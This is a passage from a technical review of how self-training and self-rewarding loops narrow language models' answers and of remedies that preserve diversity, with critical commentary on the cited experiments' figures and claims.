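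Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75. Temperature, T, is a setting that raises the model's token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them before each token is drawn. At 0.75, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two tokens become 63% and 37%. A model that imitated those samples perfectly would give the likelier token 63% at the start of the next round and 78% after four rounds. The sampler also left out the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability, so they never reached the training data. Repeated imitation can therefore narrow a model's answers even if no judge prefers any of them. DPO doesn't copy its samples this way, which might be why it kept slightly more variety.

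Wu and colleagues also asked whether the later models had learned to solve new problems. They collected the problems that a later model got right in a single attempt and the first-round model got wrong, then let the first-round model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the loop mostly taught the model to pick better among answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence for the common-sense questions, because they are multiple-choice and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right option. It is stronger for mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

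Finally, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on school mathematics and tested it on harder algebra problems, sorted into five levels. Over the rounds, accuracy on the algebra fell with imitation and with the alternating method but rose with DPO. They suggest that the loss of variety may explain the poor transfer to new problems. However, DPO also reduced variety and still did better on the algebra overall, which is evidence against a simple version of that explanation.

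They argue that DPO's improvement came from easy problems at the expense of hard ones. As evidence, they take the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels and divide it by the accuracy on the easiest. This ratio grew under all three methods, but it can grow even when accuracy improves on both levels. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

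The loop is hard to blame for the loss of variety, mainly because each round also added more training on the same problems. Separating the two effects would take a second run with the same number of updates, in which the first-round model wrote all the answers. If variety fell just as far in that run, generating new answers each round would not be the cause. Wu and colleagues did not include such a run.

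### Chosen and rejected answers converge

In a self-rewarding loop, a loss of variety can also weaken training, because the model learns from the contrast between a better and a worse answer to each prompt. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured this contrast over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training with Llama 3.1 8B. When an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, rescored the chosen and rejected answers, the gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the rounds. The trained model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

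The paper argues that this starves DPO of its signal. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model's parameters θ, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)$$

Here r̂ is the implicit reward gap, β[g(y_w) − g(y_l)]. The factor 1 − σ(r̂) weights each pair and lies between 0 and 1. The last bracket sets the direction: the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel.

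The paper puts a bound on what remains:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The h terms are the internal representations of the two answers, and C is a constant that depends on the pair. If C doesn't grow, the gradient shrinks to zero as the representations converge.

This explains well why the model learns little from similar pairs, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that self-rewarding training collapses. Commonly used optimisers rescale gradients, so a smaller gradient doesn't always produce a smaller update, though more of the update may then be noise. In the experiment, the ordinary loop's win rate on AlpacaEval was still rising in the fourth round, though its scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly. A less worrying explanation for the shrinking score gap is that a better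 model's worst answers may be nearly as good as its best.

To restore the contrast, the paper takes rejected answers from the past and chosen answers from a model trained one step ahead. One round works like this:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
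3. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces it.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting from the current model again, produces the model for the next round.

Each round of this method takes two DPO runs instead of one, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the ordinary loop. They also tested a version that used only the past rejected answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o. The starting model scored 8.7%.

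| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | Past rejected answers only | Past and future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.3% | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 24.8% | – |
| 4 | 19.9% | 25.7% | – |

After four DPO runs each, using past rejected answers alone raised the win rate by 5.8 points over the ordinary loop, and adding the future model raised it by another 2.2 points. The full method also had a higher win rate than the ordinary loop with four other models, although the two were nearly tied at about 3.4% for the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B.

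A clearer contrast in the training pairs doesn't necessarily make the model's answers more varied. The paper didn't measure how much the trained model's answers to the same prompt varied, and a stronger training signal could make them narrow faster. The pairs also resemble those in the DPO experiment by Roe and colleagues, where an implanted trait often grew stronger over the cycles. Such pairs push the model further in whatever direction it has already moved, which here included writing longer answers. Answers averaged 1,324 characters at the start and 2,063 after two rounds of the new method, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of the ordinary loop.

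### When the score collapses too

In these experiments, models lost variety while their scores rose. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a more obvious failure, in which a model improves on its training objective and then loses nearly everything it gained. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters to write programs. An automatic grader ran each program and passed or failed it, so the model didn't judge its own work. Lin used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded answers more likely.

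In one run of 200 updates, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 updates and then fell to almost zero. Lin then divided training into ten "campaigns" of 20 updates, each starting from the model the previous one produced, and repeated the chain five times. In an average campaign, the larger model peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. By the end of the chain, the larger model scored 11.8% and the smaller model 4.9%. The decline was usually abrupt, with a single update accounting for about 78% of it.

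Lin tried several remedies on the larger model:

- **A different update rule.** GRPO raised the final result to 20.7%. The typical drop within a campaign was still about 17 points, but later campaigns lost less of what earlier ones had gained.
- **Stopping early.** One rule ended each campaign soon after the point where the previous one had peaked, and passed on the best version of the model instead of the last. It reached 22.2%.
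- **Both together.** The average was 17.0% over three chains, because one of them fell to zero in its last campaign.
- **A KL penalty.** In a separate test with three campaigns of 50 updates, runs with a fixed penalty ended the campaigns at 7%, 10% and 8%. Runs without one ended at 6%, 75% and 22%.

According to Lin, the last result occurred because each campaign used the damaged model from the previous campaign as its reference, so the penalty kept training close to that damaged model. This is a practical example of the problem with resetting the reference model.

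However, the scores are noisy. Without a KL penalty, the model ended the first campaign at 6% and started the second at 63%, although the model was supposed to be the same. After five campaigns, the larger model solved 12% of one held-out set of Python problems, half as many as before training. But it solved 42% of another set, compared with 34% for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. Both results suggest that the measured collapse depends heavily on which problems the model gets.

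Lin attributes the near-zero pass rate to a loss of variety, in which training narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that earned rewards earlier. The experiments don't test this, because they tracked only whether programs passed. A model could score near zero by always writing the same wrong program or by writing many kinds of broken code.

The 200-update run had no separate campaigns, and its score still collapsed, so dividing training into rounds can't be the cause. But reinforcement learning generates new answers during training, which makes it a self-training loop with very short rounds.

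### Retraining without a judge

When a model trains on its own unselected text, there are no preferences to amplify, so any change in style must come from the imitation, the sampling or chance. Herel and Mikolov found that this kind of training ended in repeated tokens. Liu counted grammatical features to see which disappear first (*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, 2026).

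Liu used five small models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Pythia-2.8B. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them once, and the next round continued from the result. After ten rounds, GPT-2's writing had changed in opposite directions:

| Feature | Change in frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
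| Em dashes | +29% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Standard measures of complexity increased even as the writing lost variety, so someone relying on them would have concluded that it was getting richer. The share of different words in a 100-word passage rose from 89% to 98%, and the sentences' grammatical trees became 45% deeper.

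Liu proposes that a feature's "structural depth" predicts how fast it declines. Structural depth is the number of nested grammatical relations the feature requires, from 0 to 3. A writer can insert "however" almost anywhere, so it has a depth of 0, while a question or a passive has a depth of 2. Across the 17 features and five models, depth had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline. Initial frequency had a correlation of only 0.23, although the usual account of model collapse is that rare things disappear first.

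The averages for individual models are less tidy:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 (subjunctives only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Surface features became more common relative to deeper ones in every model, but only GPT-2 lost deeper features on a large scale. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common, and a very large increase in parentheses accounts for most of the rise at depth 2. In the largest model, the deeper features hardly changed. The claim in Liu's subtitle that "deep syntax dies" is therefore too strong. Some of the depths are also debatable. Liu puts "walked" at depth 1 and irregular verbs such as "went" at depth 2, although the overall correlation stays significant if both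 are at depth 1.

Unlike most of the others, this experiment controlled for the extra training. Liu put GPT-2 through the same number of rounds with 3,000 new human-written texts each time. Its features hardly changed, and depth no longer predicted anything. At least in GPT-2, then, the shift came from the text the model had written, not from more training alone.

How the model sampled that text also mattered. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.9, left out unlikely tokens and penalised repeated words. In a five-round test that sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, surface features fell by about 11% on average instead of growing, and features at depth 2 fell by 26.5%. Narrower sampling made nearly all the features decline. The growing use of "however" therefore seems to depend on the sampling settings as well as on the training loop. The penalty on repeated words could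 also explain why the vocabulary became more varied, though Liu didn't test that.

Roe and colleagues found less change with plain retraining. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and trained each new model to imitate the previous one's answers. Given enough examples, the traits mostly persisted without growing, in one case for twenty cycles. When the models imitated documents instead of answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. A small change in the number of starting examples could also prevent growth, as superstitious optimism took over with 24 examples but died out with 26.

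Whether changes accumulate may depend more on keeping the trained weights between rounds than on the type of training. In their imitation experiments, each cycle normally restarted from the original model, which may be why imitation looked safer than DPO, where the traits often grew. Restarting also stopped most of the growth under DPO. Liu's models continued from the previous round and changed a lot without any preference training.

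Imitation mostly exaggerates what a model already tends to write, whereas preference training can make a rare style common if it keeps winning comparisons. The resulting style can become more extreme than anyone intended. By the fourth cycle of one of Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, the average sentence had become very short and the model was producing strings of lines like "You're not broken. You're not failing", yet an AI judge's rating of coherence had dropped only slightly.

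### How much variety disappears without a loop?

Open models with published checkpoints offer another comparison, because developers usually train them in successive stages without repeated self-rewarding rounds. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three lines of Olmo 3, all starting from the same base model with seven billion parameters:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
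- **Instruct** went through the same three types of training, but its fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

The researchers sampled sixteen answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety:

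| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost 62 points of variety when it was trained to imitate other models' answers, before any preference training. A model can therefore lose much of its variety without a self-rewarding loop or even a judge. The study attributes the loss to the narrow source of the examples, since two related teachers tend to write alike. Switching off Think's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore the variety, so the answer format wasn't the only cause.

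DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left to lose, although the two lines also used partly different preference pairs. Similarly, a small loss in a late round of a training loop might mean only that earlier rounds had already removed most of the variety. Comparing each round only with the previous one would hide this, so researchers should also compare each round with the original model.

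RL-Zero trained on its own answers throughout and had no KL penalty, but it kept nearly all of the base model's variety. This suggests that learning from one's own output needn't cause a collapse. However, RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it changed so little. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The type of reward also mattered. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the variety, and versions trained on code kept 88%.

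Other experiments did find narrowing during a single run of reinforcement learning. *ReCo* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and found that its answers shared more and more of their wording as the reward rose. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model in training eventually solved fewer of the training questions than its base model did with the same number of attempts. Its answers had become less varied even on questions it had never solved, where it had no correct answer to reinforce. The paper concludes that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones, which supports the idea that a habit rewarded on some prompts can affect a model's answers to others.

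These results may not conflict with RL-Zero's. Both papers looked at the kind of problem the model was training on, whereas the Olmo figure averages over 15 tasks, many unrelated to the reward. *ReCo* also measured wording instead of meaning. In both of the other Olmo lines, reinforcement learning made the wording more uniform on nearly every task, even though Think's answers became slightly more varied in meaning.

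### How much of the loss was only errors?

Part of the variety that Olmo 3 lost consisted of wrong answers. The table shows how much of the total loss remained when only correct answers counted:

| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
| --- | --- |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

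On HumanEval, variety fell mostly because training removed errors, though a comparison of program structure suggested that Think's correct solutions were more alike than the embeddings showed. In mathematics, more than half of the lost variety was among correct answers. These shares come from comparing the finished models with the base model, so they can't be assigned to one stage of training. Wu and colleagues found that their loops also made correct answers less varied, but they didn't calculate how much of the total loss this accounted for.

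Stories have no correct answers, so the study could only compare quality and variety side by side. The Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's over 97% of the time but were far less varied. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. None of the three lines improved the stories while keeping their variety, but RL-Zero wasn't rewarded for good writing, so this doesn't prove that better stories have to be more alike.

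The losses were largest on subjects where variety matters a great deal. On prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, though this measure can't show whether any views disappeared.

The Olmo 3 results don't show how much a self-rewarding loop would add to these losses. None of its model lines repeated DPO on pairs that the latest model had written and judged, and the lines differ in their data as well as their stages. Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and raised that figure to 62%. Its "38% loss" at that stage is therefore relative to the base model, and variety actually rose during the stage. The study attributes the rise to the wider range of sources, although retraining an already narrowed model may also have affected variety. A collapsed model can evidently regain some variety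 if it trains on more varied answers from outside.

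## Can training be made to preserve varied answers?

Self-training narrows the range of a model's answers because common answers that score well become more common each round. Developers can counter this by favouring uncommon answers when they choose the training data, set the reward or define the objective. They can also build variety into the model before self-training starts, or spread the training over several models. Most of these remedies rely on a measure of how different two answers are, so they are subject to that measure's weaknesses.

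### Choosing varied training pairs

The simplest remedy keeps DPO and changes only the preference pairs it trains on. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested this in *DIVE* on Mistral 7B over six rounds, with separate runs on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). In each round, the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every training problem. The researchers marked the solutions against the known answers and built up to five pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference, so any loss of variety could compound.

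DIVE changes how the loop picks the solutions for these pairs:

1. It adds the solutions from all earlier rounds to the new ones.
2. It removes outliers, which are solutions whose embeddings lie unusually far from the rest.
3. It picks one solution at random, then keeps adding whichever remaining solution makes the selected set most varied.

Qin and colleagues added the second step because selecting only for variety could lower accuracy. If nine correct solutions use the same equation and a tenth reaches the right number by guessing, the third step would select the guess almost at once. The second step filters out the guess, but it could also remove a rare, valid method, because both look unusual.

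The table shows each loop's most accurate round. Variety is one minus the average embedding similarity among correct solutions.

| Loop | GSM8K variety | GSM8K accuracy | MATH variety | MATH accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified, 10 solutions | 0.111 | 70.4% | 0.247 | 17.6% |
| Unmodified, 50 solutions | 0.106 | 71.8% | 0.228 | 18.6% |
| Pooling only, 50 solutions | 0.118 | 71.6% | 0.247 | 19.0% |
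| Selection only, 50 solutions | 0.145 | 71.6% | 0.264 | 18.8% |
| Pooling and selection, 50 solutions | 0.152 | 72.2% | 0.273 | 19.4% |

With 50 solutions per problem, the full method raised variety by 43% on GSM8K and 20% on MATH without lowering accuracy. It was also ahead of the unmodified loop in every round, and the gap widened over time. The round-by-round comparison matters because the best round can differ between loops, so the table alone could mislead.

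Sampling more solutions without selecting among them reduced variety on both data sets. One possible reason is that a model given 50 attempts sometimes gets even easy problems wrong, so more easy problems supply pairs. Variety fell most on easy problems, dropping among correct solutions by 44% on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and by 20% on the hardest fifth.

Qin and colleagues also found that keeping old solutions preserved more variety than generating extra new ones. They compared two loops whose pools grew from 10 to 60 solutions per problem over the six rounds. The first kept its earlier solutions and added to them, while the second generated a larger fresh set each time. The first loop needed only 60 samples per problem in total, against 210 for the second. Stored examples of a method remain available even when the model has nearly stopped using it and new ones are difficult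 to sample.

The added variety didn't help the model solve more problems. With 50 attempts, the full method solved 97.2% of the GSM8K problems and 58.6% of the MATH problems, while the unmodified loop solved 97.5% and 60.6%. The model mostly gained more ways to write solutions to problems it could already solve.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different rule for picking pairs for open-ended requests. The rule divides the answers into a top and a bottom tier by score, as Meta-Rewarding does, but ignores length. The most unusual answer in the top tier becomes the chosen answer, and the most typical answer in the bottom tier becomes the rejected answer. In the earlier invented example with seven scored answers, the top tier at ρ = 0.3 contains A, B and C. If A and B are lists with headings and C is plain prose, C becomes the chosen answer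 even though A and B scored slightly higher.

Lanchantin and colleagues measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are, or by asking a language model. The first measure makes longer answers look more unusual, so in one experiment the researchers averaged the log-probability over tokens.

In that experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Before training, the model named the person "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. A simple program checked the format and gave every valid answer the same reward, so the training pairs contrasted rare valid answers with common ones. The researchers also included pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect quality.

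When training generated new pairs at every step, the new rule produced up to 45.6% more variety than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO collapsed further with new pairs than with a fixed set, whereas the new rule worked better with them. This makes sense because once "Astrid" becomes rare in the new pairs, it no longer counts as a typical answer, and the rule stops pushing it down. A fixed set of pairs would keep pushing the name down.

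On a story-writing task, the rule increased variety by 74.6% with win rates similar to those of standard methods. The rewards in both tasks came from outside the model. In a self-rewarding loop, a judge that underrates plain prose could keep it out of the top tier, so the rule would never apply to it.

### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Majority-vote training gives the same reward to every answer that agrees with the vote, however similar those answers are. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the vote but give higher rewards for unusual reasoning. In the October 2026 version of their method, EVOL-RL, the vote uses 64 answers to each problem, and training uses 32 of them.

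EVOL-RL measures novelty by comparing embeddings of the answers' reasoning. The novelty of answer *i* is

$$u_i = 1 - \big(\alpha\, \bar{s}_i + (1-\alpha)\, m_i\big)$$

Here s̄ is the answer's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, m is its similarity to the closest answer on either side, and α is 0.5. EVOL-RL rescales novelty on each side separately so that it runs from 0 to 1, and calls the result ũ. The reward is then

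$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if the answer agrees with the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if it disagrees} \\ -1 & \text{if it has no valid final result} \end{cases}$$

Answers in the majority get between 0.5 and 1, and those in the minority get between −1 and −0.5. Since these bands don't overlap, even the most original minority answer gets less than the dullest majority one. Here is an invented group of seven answers to "What is 15% of 80?":

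| Answer | Result | Reasoning | Novelty | Rescaled | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | Fractions | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 | Fractions, almost word for word | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 12 | Fractions, reworded | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| D | 12 | Takes 80% of 15 instead | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 |
| E | 1.2 | Misplaces the decimal point | 0.18 | 0 | −1.00 |
| F | 1.2 | Makes the same slip | 0.18 | 0 | −1.00 |
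| G | 14 | D's method, with a slip at the end | 0.30 | 1 | −0.50 |

D's average similarity to A, B and C is 0.60, and its closest neighbour is G, at 0.80. Its novelty is 1 minus the average of these two figures, or 0.30. The group's average reward is close to zero, so GRPO gives D about twice as large a push as A. Majority voting alone would give A, B, C and D the same push. G also gets a smaller penalty than E and F, so training discourages the common mistake more than the unusual one.

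When all the valid answers agree, majority voting alone rewards them equally, so the model gets no training signal. EVOL-RL still makes the unusual answers more likely and the typical ones less likely, even if all of them are correct. Its rescaling of novelty scores also gives full credit to the most unusual answer in each of the majority and minority groups, even when the differences are tiny, so some of the signal may be noise.

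An entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping support the novelty reward. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Asymmetric clipping loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so rare answers that earn high rewards can become more likely in fewer updates.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers, then tested it on AIME 2025. Majority voting alone lowered pass@16 from 30.0% to 18.5%, while EVOL-RL raised it to 42.0%. Pass@1 was 4.6% with majority voting and 17.1% with EVOL-RL. On the training problems, the majority-vote model scored 16.7% with either one attempt or sixteen, so the extra attempts solved no additional problems. EVOL-RL's lead averaged 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 points on pass@16 across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests.

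Variety matters most when the majority vote is wrong, because the loop can recover only if the model still produces the right answer sometimes. Zhou and colleagues counted how often at least one minority answer was correct on problems where the majority was wrong. Over a full run on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with majority voting alone but stayed at about 50% with EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL still gives correct minority answers a negative reward, so recovery is possible but not guaranteed.

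The table shows pass@16 for the same model when Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Removed | Trained on MATH-500, tested on AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH-500, tested on AIME 2025 | Trained on AIME 2024, tested on AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 43.2% | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Novelty reward | 27.0% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 38.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 31.8% | 31.3% | 31.1% |
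| Entropy bonus and clipping | 38.8% | 37.4% | 32.2% |

The novelty reward made the largest difference in the first column, but on AIME 2025 the other parts mattered as much or more, so the gains can't all come from rewarding novelty. Removing both supporting parts often hurt performance less than removing only one, which shows that the parts interact.

### When does a variety term cover every correct method?

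Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their method. It maximises

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}[d(y,y')]$$

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the dissimilarity of two answers drawn independently, and λ sets the weight on variety. The theorem assumes that the correct answers fall into at least two methods. Any two different answers by the same method have dissimilarity D_in, and any two answers by different methods have a larger dissimilarity, D_out. If D_max is the largest dissimilarity between any two answers, and

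$$0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{2 D_{\max}}$$

then every optimal model gives all its probability to correct answers and some probability to every correct method.

When λ is below its upper limit, an optimal model puts no probability on wrong answers. Moving a little probability from a wrong answer to a correct one raises the reward by 1 per unit moved and lowers the variety term by at most 2λD_max, and below the limit the increase always exceeds the reduction. The variety term then determines how the probability is divided among the correct answers.

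The share of method *m*, which has N_m possible answers, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{in}}) + D_{\text{in}}/N_m}$$

If D_in is 0.2 and D_out is 0.6, a method with only one possible answer gets 41% of the probability and a method with ten gets 59%. Methods with more possible answers still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than if every answer were equally likely.

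The theorem assumes that the correct answers are known during training, whereas EVOL-RL uses only the answer that won the vote. If that answer is wrong, the same argument supports many different routes to it. The theorem also describes the best possible model and doesn't prove that training will reach it.

### Changing the objective

Sinha and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning favours popular answers because it reinforces them more often. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's probability. An answer that is four times as common then gets a quarter of the reward each time, and the two effects cancel. The ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

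$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

If the rewards are equal, the more common answer becomes less likely until both are equally likely. More generally, training stabilises when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the earlier example, two correct methods started with 40% and 30% of the answers, and ordinary training widened the gap. If the scaling treats the methods as separate outcomes and wrong answers get zero reward, each method ends up with 50%.

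In practice, the method estimates probabilities from the sampled group. If 12 of 16 answers give one valid result and three give another, each of the 12 gets a reward of 1.33 and each of the three gets 5.33, so the rewards for each result total 16. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extremely large rewards for very rare results.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding all the causal graphs that fit some data. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. In a drug-design task, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules, while an established method found 5,695.

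These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% across group sizes and probability limits, and larger groups didn't always improve it.

The method also has to recognise when two answers are the same. That is easy for graphs and molecules, but no two essays are identical. In a group of 16 different essays, each has an estimated frequency of one in sixteen, so the scaling multiplies every reward by 16. GRPO's normalisation then cancels this shared factor, and the method has no effect. When a mathematics question has only one correct result, there are no other correct results to balance. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, the model still collapsed onto a few routes to each outcome.

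Making answers likely in proportion to their reward is also undesirable when a judge scores on a scale. An answer scoring one out of five would be a fifth as likely as one scoring five. Poor answers usually far outnumber good ones, so together they could take up most of the probability.

Entropy bonuses are an older remedy that doesn't require comparing answers. They add a term to the objective, the average entropy of the next token multiplied by a coefficient. A coefficient that is too small doesn't stop the narrowing, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B explode by step 40, but 0.001 did not. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that the best coefficient depends on how hard the problems are. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped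 suddenly and answers became much longer.

Language models are especially sensitive to the bonus because they choose from a large vocabulary many times per answer. *TRE* (2026) points out that a vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, most of them wrong at any given point, and that the bonus spreads probability over them indiscriminately. If this adds a 0.1% chance of a bad token at each step, a 100-token answer has a 10% chance of containing one, and a 1,000-token answer 63%. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case, in which the model ends up choosing tokens uniformly at random.

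The right coefficient can also change during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a bonus that is balanced at step 50 but too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one solution, applying the bonus only when entropy falls below a threshold and adjusting its strength automatically. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also restricts the bonus to a smaller set of tokens.

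It is still unclear how much these bonuses help. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have had strong results both with and without them. Even a well-tuned bonus can't ensure variety in ideas, because varying between synonyms also raises token entropy.

### Protecting variety before the loop

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can remove much of a model's variety before any preference training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent this with annotation anchoring, which separates the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

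1. During pretraining, short tags come before each passage and describe its content, such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, tags and an answer. The loss leaves out the tags, so training teaches the model how to answer but not which tags to choose.
3. In use, the model writes its own tags first and then an answer that fits them.

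Given the prompt "Once upon a time", one model tagged its story with Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, then wrote about them. Springer and colleagues measured the variety of such stories by labelling eight attributes, including genre and location, and averaging the entropy of the labels. Among models with 2.5 billion parameters, the pretrained one scored 8.56, the conventionally fine-tuned one 6.88 and the anchored one 8.30, so anchoring prevented about 85% of the loss in variety. The anchored model scored 36.4% on school mathematics and the conventional one 35.4%, so the extra variety brought no obvious loss of performance.

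Springer and colleagues used a single pass of supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training or repeated rounds. Leaving the tags out of the loss doesn't freeze the weights that produce them, so many rounds could still change which tags the model prefers. Developers also can't easily add the method to an existing model, since variety stayed close to that of conventional fine-tuning when the researchers skipped the tags in pretraining. The tags describe content, so stories set in Baghdad and Berlin could still have the same tone and layout.

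*PRISM* prepares a model for later training without changing its pretraining. It fine-tunes the model on several different correct answers to each prompt, selected from the output of several teacher models. It also adds random noise to the embeddings of a few special tokens in the prompt, during both training and use. The model learns to use the noise to choose which kind of answer to give, so new noise tends to produce a different answer.

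Later reinforcement learning did less damage to PRISM than to a conventionally fine-tuned model. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, it lowered the conventional model's pass@64 from 87.1% to 84.8% but raised PRISM's from 87.2% to 89.0%. When sampling was less random, both scores fell, but PRISM's fell less. The noise isn't guaranteed to work, because a model can ignore it and do equally well on the training objective.

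### Training several models on separate data

Variety can also survive across a group of models even if each one is narrow. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training on its share, each copy wrote continuations of passages. They then pooled and shuffled all the output and divided it among the copies for the next round of training, for ten rounds in total. No judge selected the text, so the experiment tested model collapse without preferences.

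Hodel and West measured perplexity on human-written text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They found that a single copy of OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, had the best average perplexity only when the average covered the first three rounds or fewer. Over all ten rounds, four copies did best. The group of 16 started badly because each copy was trained on only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved as the single model got worse. With a 350-million-parameter model, 16 copies did best over ten rounds.

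One explanation is that text from another model contains information that a model's own output lacks. But copies in larger groups also train on less text per round, which helps when that text is poor. Hodel and West's further tests suggest that the amount of text doesn't fully explain the result.

Perplexity measures how well a group keeps its knowledge of human text, not how varied its answers to a prompt are. The benefit might also be smaller with preference training. If all the models trained on verdicts from judges with the same length bias, they could converge on long answers despite starting from different data.

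### Can a model fake variety?

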